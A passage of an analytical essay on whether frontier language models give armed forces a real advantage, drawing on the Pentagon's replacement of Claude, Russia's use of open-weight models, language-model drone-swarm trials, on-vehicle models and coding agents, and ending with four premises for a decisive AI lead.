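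Replacing a model over several months is also much easier than losing it overnight. The appeals court's majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The evidence before Judge Lin was that Anthropic couldn't shut down an installed model, but a software fault or a bombed data center could. A headquarters that lost its only language model during a campaign would have none until engineers connected another. If a second model were already tested and connected, the gap might last minutes, which is a good reason to keep several models, whoever was right about the contract.

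The department's behavior suggests that it would have preferred to keep Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that the model had "exquisite capabilities", though he added that many other vendors were available. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract. But the war in Iran had just begun, and the department might have wanted to avoid changing its software during a war even if it thought a rival's model was just as good.

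### An exception in cybersecurity

On April 7, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying Mythos that month. Senior White House officials also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss working together on the model.

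The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest was getting rid of an older one. This is the best evidence in the episode that a particular laboratory's model had something its rivals lacked, or at least that officials thought so. It shows demand, not results. Anthropic had also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers, and an agency may try a free product without expecting much from it. If Sankar's statement in October covered the NSA, the agency had stopped using the model by then.

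A small lead could matter more in cybersecurity than in most headquarters work, where a report summary from the second-best model is usually almost as useful as one from the best. The first side to find a flaw in a widely used program can repair or exploit it before anyone else knows about it, so a model that finds the flaw two months early may decide the outcome.

### The records that could settle it

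The department probably already has much of the evidence it would need to measure what Claude added. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the department and its cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real work, then compare the answers with those of other models and of people. Four kinds of record would be especially useful:

- the scores of Claude and its replacements on the same prompts;
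- the output of the same headquarters before and after the switch, with staff numbers and the errors that reviewers found later;
- the output of offices that switched early, compared with that of offices still waiting;
- the output during outages, when analysts had no language model at all.

The outage records matter most for judging language models as a class, because the other three only compare one model with another. If analysts put off work until the model came back, an outage of a few hours would understate the loss, so the comparison should continue for several days after the outage.

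The department may have started with the offices that were easiest to switch, so an analyst comparing early and late switchers would have to match offices that did similar work.

### Russia runs other countries' models

Russia's armed forces use language models even though the country has no leading laboratory. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels, found that Russian developers adapt open-weight models for military use, including LLaMA from the United States, Mistral from France and Qwen from China. They run these models on their own closed systems, which spares Russia the cost of developing a large model from scratch.

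An open-weight model has an advantage over Claude because nobody can withdraw a copy that an army has already downloaded. Russian units faced the loss of a service in 2024, when their own government banned Discord, a chat platform made for video gamers that they used to stream drone video and coordinate attacks. The ban disrupted those networks, though many units have kept using Discord through connections that hide their location. Borrowed software can also be tampered with. In early 2025 somebody circulated a doctored version of AlpineQuest, a hiking map that Russian troops used to mark targets, and it secretly sent out their locations and files. An open-weight model could hide flaws too, but a closed network would make it hard for the model to send anything out.

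The Russian military rates its own AI on a technology readiness scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). Software that analyzes images and sound is rated 6 to 9, while software that analyzes text is rated only 1 to 3, which means it is still experimental. According to CSIS, the difference is deliberate, because better vision helps drones hit targets now and the war supplies plenty of training data.

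CSIS also blames immature designs, a shortage of certified software and organizational barriers for Russia's slow progress with text. An army that can't get a technology to work has little choice but to treat it as secondary, so Russia's priorities are weak evidence that language models add little. They are better evidence that an army can fight a major war for years without relying on these models.

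Some of Russia's largest gains in speed came from software that seems to need no AI. With a program called Glaz, a drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's data and sends them to a second program, Groza, which calculates how to aim the gun. The operator marks where the first shell lands, and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS reports that this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

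A Russian colonel told an interviewer that his country's forces strike roughly 300 targets a day. This is close to the US average in Iran, although shelling a vehicle near the front is much simpler than bombing a defended site hundreds of kilometers away. The colonel also had a motive to exaggerate. If his number is even roughly right, it adds to the evidence from Gaza that armed forces can strike at this pace without a frontier model.

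### How a lead of months can disappear

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. An army with access to the frontier keeps that lead only if it puts new models into use quickly. Its lead in the field, in months, is:

lead = g + r − u

Here g is how far open-weight models trail the frontier, r is how long a rival takes to put a new open-weight model into use, and u is how long the army takes to do the same with a new frontier model. Suppose that g is six months and r is two. If the Pentagon meets its own 30-day target, it leads by seven months. If it takes eight months, it has no lead, even though American laboratories are still ahead. The lead would also disappear on a classified network that went eight months without an update, for instance because of a contract dispute.

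The clearest military lead in CSIS's study came from sharing data and controlling drones, which don't require a frontier model. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their own forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones, and pointed to systems such as Delta. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own side's weakness. The gap was several times longer than the one between open-weight and frontier models.

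None of the three wars is a clean test of whether a lead in frontier models gives a military advantage. Neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to depend on these models on the front line. The United States had such a lead over Iran, but it also had aircraft, satellites and missiles that Iran could not match, and it would have had the advantage without Claude. No public evidence from these wars shows that a lead of a few months in language models produced a military advantage, though the comparisons are too rough to rule out a small one.

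## Whether general-purpose models can take over the work of narrow ones

A frontier model doesn't fit on a small drone and answers too slowly to steer one into a moving truck. It could still take over some of the narrow systems' work if it gave drones their orders or wrote the software that narrow systems use, or if engineers shrank it to run on a vehicle. Companies and researchers tried all three approaches in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulations and demonstrations.

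### Commanding drones in plain language

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let one person direct a mixed group of drones by speaking or typing. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's drone warfare group, said he wants commanders to use plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors" (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

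Suppose an officer says, "Search the wood north of the river, report any vehicles and stay west of the road." Speech software turns this into text. A language model splits the order into tasks, specifying, for example, three search areas, a flying height and a boundary. Ordinary software checks each drone's battery and range, and the officer approves the plan. Each drone then flies on its own autopilot while a small detector looks for vehicles. The general model replaces the menu the officer would otherwise use to enter the tasks, while narrow models still find the vehicles and steer the drones.

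The competitors disagreed about how much a general model should do beyond translating commands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commands and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI were working on the whole project, whose later phases include finding and attacking targets. Several defense officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation.

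Anthropic also submitted a proposal to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, but the Pentagon did not choose it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's proposal advanced, but the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review.

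The contest was supposed to take six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a November 19 statement that the department will publish the results when the contest ends. Ten months after the launch, outsiders therefore can't tell which software worked or whether a language model improved any of it.

In a February demonstration by Scout AI (2026), a California startup, a commander gave an objective, and the company's Fury model wrote a plan, asked for approval and sent orders to one ground vehicle and several drones. When a drone found the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* shows the drones destroying the target. Fury then assessed the damage. Fury reads each vehicle's technical documents and writes instructions that the vehicle's existing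 software accepts, so engineers don't have to change the flight controls.

Scout says it used real vehicles without scripts or manual control. But a film of one success doesn't show how many attempts failed. The company also says the software works with poor communications, though it published no test of that.

Results are better in simulation. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), one written instruction started a search by several drones, which found the incident in about 244 of 255 simulated missions. The researchers used three different general models, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory's model. They plan to compare the method with a person drawing routes on a map and to try it on real drones, but we don't yet know whether the language model saves time or finds more incidents than a person would.

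Models did worse in an earlier test. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, manage simulated drones from takeoff to the end of the mission. The models were unreliable even on simple tasks when they worked alone. They did much better with planning tools, such as a standard algorithm for spreading drones over an area, and with automatic prompts when they made an invalid request or stopped too early. A working swarm therefore depended partly on ordinary software. Current models may need less help, but using more tokens did not reliably improve results in this test.

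Delay still matters for planning, though less than for steering. In *SkySim* (2026), a cloud model took about 34 seconds to plan for three drones and about 50 for a larger group, while a local safety program checked the drones' movements 20 times a second. A drone flying at 90 kilometers an hour covers 850 meters in 34 seconds. Engineers can shorten the wait by restricting what the model may write. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that accepts only a small set of commands, such as "takeoff" and "rotate", and gets its answer in under half a second. That is fast enough to change a plan in flight, though a drone at 90 kilometers an hour would still travel about 12 meters in that time.

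Faster orders help much only if giving orders takes up most of the operator's time. In a hypothetical case where each drone needs 60 seconds of attention every five minutes, 10 for orders and 50 for checking what it has found, one operator can handle five drones. If orders took no time, the operator could handle six. Having software do the checks would save far more time, but software would then decide what counts as a target.

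Some coordination may not need a language model. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes an October test at Fort Knox in which one robotic vehicle spotted a possible target and stopped, and two others moved up to support it before a simulated rocket strike. A person could review what the vehicles found and decide whether to attack. The article mentions no general-purpose model.

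None of these systems has a public record of use in combat. Ukrainian developers are also still testing tools for coordinated swarms (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). One chief executive envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*).

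### Shrinking a model until it fits

A model that runs on the vehicle doesn't need a link to a data center. Engineers can make a general model smaller by storing its parameters less precisely, or by training a small model on a large one's answers. Stored less precisely, at 4 bits each instead of 16, twenty billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes instead of 40. That fits on a good laptop, but not on the 8-gigabyte onboard computer on which researchers timed drone detectors.

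FitzGerald and colleagues stored much of their 20-billion-parameter military model in 4-bit form. It made about 35 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 on questions about infantry and other combat arms, but about 69 percent more on questions for combat medics, with both models set to reason at length. Good results on one job therefore don't show that a shrunken model will do another equally well. This weakens the main reason for putting a general model on a vehicle, which is that it can do many jobs.

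Computing power is a limit as well as memory. *AERIS* (2026) notes that language models need so much of it that small aircraft have difficulty running one for long. The 2-billion-parameter model that followed moving targets in earlier flight tests was small enough to answer quickly, but researchers had tuned it for that task. A general-purpose model becomes more like a narrow system as engineers shrink it and tune it for one job.

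Ground vehicles can carry bigger computers. In April 2026 a TechCrunch reporter rode in an all-terrain vehicle driven by Scout's model (*Coby Adcock’s Scout AI raises $100 million to train its models*). It is a vision-language-action model, which is based on a language model but takes in camera images and outputs movements. After six weeks of training on these vehicles, it kept to the right on wide trails and to the middle of narrow ones, as its human drivers had. But it slowed suddenly a few times on a 6.5-kilometer loop when it was uncertain, and it was not ready to drive fully off-road.

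Six weeks is fast, and supports Scout's idea that a model with broad training needs less data for a new job. But the company has not published a comparison with a narrow driving system trained on the same routes. Its vehicles also use conventional software and other kinds of AI. Scout started from existing language models and won't say which ones, so outsiders can't tell whether it needed a frontier model or whether a free open-weight one was enough.

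At the time of the visit, no company had deployed such models operationally. The US Army was still evaluating the vehicles. Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2025) reports contracts totaling about $15.5 million for prototypes due in May 2026. The tests will inform later decisions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*. Scout is also one of 20 companies whose technology the 1st Cavalry Division is using in training. When the division next deploys, in 2027, it is expected to take the products that performed well. Scout's executives expect the first uses to be carrying water and ammunition.

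For small drones, Scout is working on a compromise in which a larger "quarterback" aircraft carries the computer and commands armed drones nearby. The short link between them is harder to jam than a long one. But the enemy could disable the whole group by shooting down the larger aircraft, unless the smaller drones can finish the attack alone. To do that, they would need terminal guidance, which Ukraine already puts on drones for about $100.

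### Coding agents and the systems they leave behind

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them and corrects them based on the results. If an enemy repaints its trucks, an agent could sort the new footage, draft labels, retrain a drone's detector and test it against the old version. The drone would carry only the new detector, so anyone who inspected it would see a narrow system, and anyone who compared hit rates would credit narrow AI alone for any improvement.

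Researchers have tried using general-purpose models for several parts of this work. FitzGerald and colleagues used language models to produce the 1.6 million records on which they trained their military model. One summarized documents, a second wrote questions and answers, and a third kept, repaired or discarded those questions and answers. At a minute per record, one person would have needed more than 13 working years just to write the records. The team ran these models with self-hosting software, so they were probably open-weight models and not the best closed ones.

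Language models have had mixed results when used to program swarms. Iannoli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared two standard swarm algorithms with versions that used a language model. The language-model versions did worse at flocking but better at an ant-based search method. Another team had one AI agent write mission code and a second send back corrections after simulated flights. This could improve the code before takeoff, but the code could not change during the mission.

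Much less is known about what coding agents have contributed to fielded weapons. Even the account of the prototypes that specialists built for US Transportation Command doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. One of the bans on Claude still let contractors use it to write military software, so a frontier model may already have improved narrow systems without any public record of it.

Coding agents can't remove every delay. Even if an agent did all the later work instantly, the team behind Zvook, the Ukrainian microphone network, would still spend about a week recording a new type of drone. Soldiers would then have to test and install the new version. Coding agents should help more when the footage already exists and engineers are scarce.

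An army that uses a general-purpose model to help build a detector also depends less on the laboratory supplying the model than one whose analysts query it every day. If the laboratory withdrew the model, the analysts would lose it at once. The detector would keep working, but the army could not update it as quickly. A rival with a slightly older coding agent could probably build a similar detector, so the main advantage of a better agent would be faster updates.

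### Four premises for a decisive lead

Some writers expect frontier models to matter far more in future wars than they have so far. The argument that they will become decisive needs four premises:

1. Frontier models improve fast.
2. The improvement carries over to military tasks.
3. Those tasks are what limits an armed force.
4. The leader stays ahead long enough to use its lead.

Someone who finds each of the four premises likely can still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If each premise had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 percent.

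The first premise has the best evidence. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the length of tasks AI could finish with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The main objection is that most of these were software tasks that a computer could score. Tests can show within minutes whether a program works, but a commander may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. This is a reason to doubt that AI will improve as fast at every task, but it doesn't refute the premise.

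Some evidence supports the second premise. A language model given a description of a drone's commands can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into a flight plan without training for that task. Claude Opus 5.5 also beat retrained satellite models on some questions about disaster damage. The main objection is that military tasks often depend on secret data and on an enemy who changes behavior to fool the software. Bigger models have also improved little at finding small objects from the air. Lieutenant Colonel Nick Rinaldi, who supervises Scout's work for one Army laboratory, told TechCrunch that automated targeting is hard and that the Army is unlikely to use it outside constrained environments soon, though he finds the new models promising. The premise is therefore more plausible for planning and paperwork than for recognizing and hitting targets.

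The best support for the third premise is the shortage of people. Jay Adams, a retired Army captain who leads Scout's operations, argues that the United States could not face huge numbers of cheap drones if each of its own drones needed a pilot. His company sells a solution to this problem, but SkyFall, a Ukrainian maker of interceptors, describes a similar problem in training pilots.

The objection is that armies also run short of weapons, sensors and working radio links. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* says that adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States has been slow to field them at scale. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports a plan to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one competition. Ukraine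 recorded about 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026. At that pace, 60,000 drones would last nine days if each struck once.

Even a better model is limited by how many drones have been built and what sensors have detected. Jamming can also cut a drone's link to a large model running elsewhere, which favors small software on the drone itself. Better models might still ease some shortages, for example by helping engineers design a cheaper drone or by improving target selection so that fewer strikes are needed.

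A more radical reply is that advanced AI could invent a way around the shortages. In the RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre and Predd (2025) discuss the possibility of a "wonder weapon" suddenly appearing, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not respond in kind. By artificial general intelligence they mean, roughly, AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They present the wonder weapon as a possibility governments should prepare for, not a forecast, and note that new technologies have rarely had such immediate and decisive effects; nuclear weapons are the usual exception.

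The argument is strongest for cyber operations, because a general model's skill at reading and writing code is itself the military capability and is useful without a drone or missile. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. But an attacker who has found a flaw must still reach a military network, which may not be connected to the internet, and use the intrusion to help forces in the field. By then, a defender with the same model may have repaired the flaw.

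The authors disagree most clearly about the fourth premise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come closest to accepting the whole argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think a state could dominate the others if it alone controlled AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its lead could grow quickly if AI took over the research that improves AI. They also expect rivals to sabotage a project that threatened to get that far ahead, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If they are right about the sabotage, the leading state may never get to use its lead. Schmidt also founded the company that makes the Hornet drone, an example of narrow military AI.

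Horowitz (2018) puts more weight on adoption in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. An armed force needs money to buy a technology and must often change its organization to use it well. He expects AI that companies develop for civilian markets to spread quickly, which would shorten the leader's advantage, while AI built only for military use would be harder to copy. On that view, a narrow system trained on secret combat footage could give a longer lead than a chatbot that many governments can buy.

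Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI with electricity, which changed armed forces over decades through its use in factories, communications and many other areas. They expect the largest gains to go to countries whose wider economy can supply the skills and equipment, not simply to the country that made the first breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a similar argument about civilian AI, that people and institutions change slowly even when the technology improves fast, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Both arguments are compatible with the models becoming very capable.

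Recent military schedules support the skeptics. Scout's Army contract dates from August 2025, soldiers were due to test the prototypes nine months later, and the 1st Cavalry Division may deploy with such products in 2027. Tsvok, Ukraine's defense AI chief, told Gatopoulos and Arhirova that a networked battlefield of coordinated smart weapons could arrive in three to five years. These timelines are much longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail the frontier. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight on May 1, without a matching increase in the staff who test the models.

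Armies can adopt software faster than vehicles, though, and one that already has the connections can install a new model in weeks. War also speeds up adoption, as it did with terminal guidance in Ukraine. The skeptics' case would weaken most if AI-run research stretched the leader's advantage from months to years, because even a slow army would then have time to use it. One early sign would be a widening gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which outsiders can measure.
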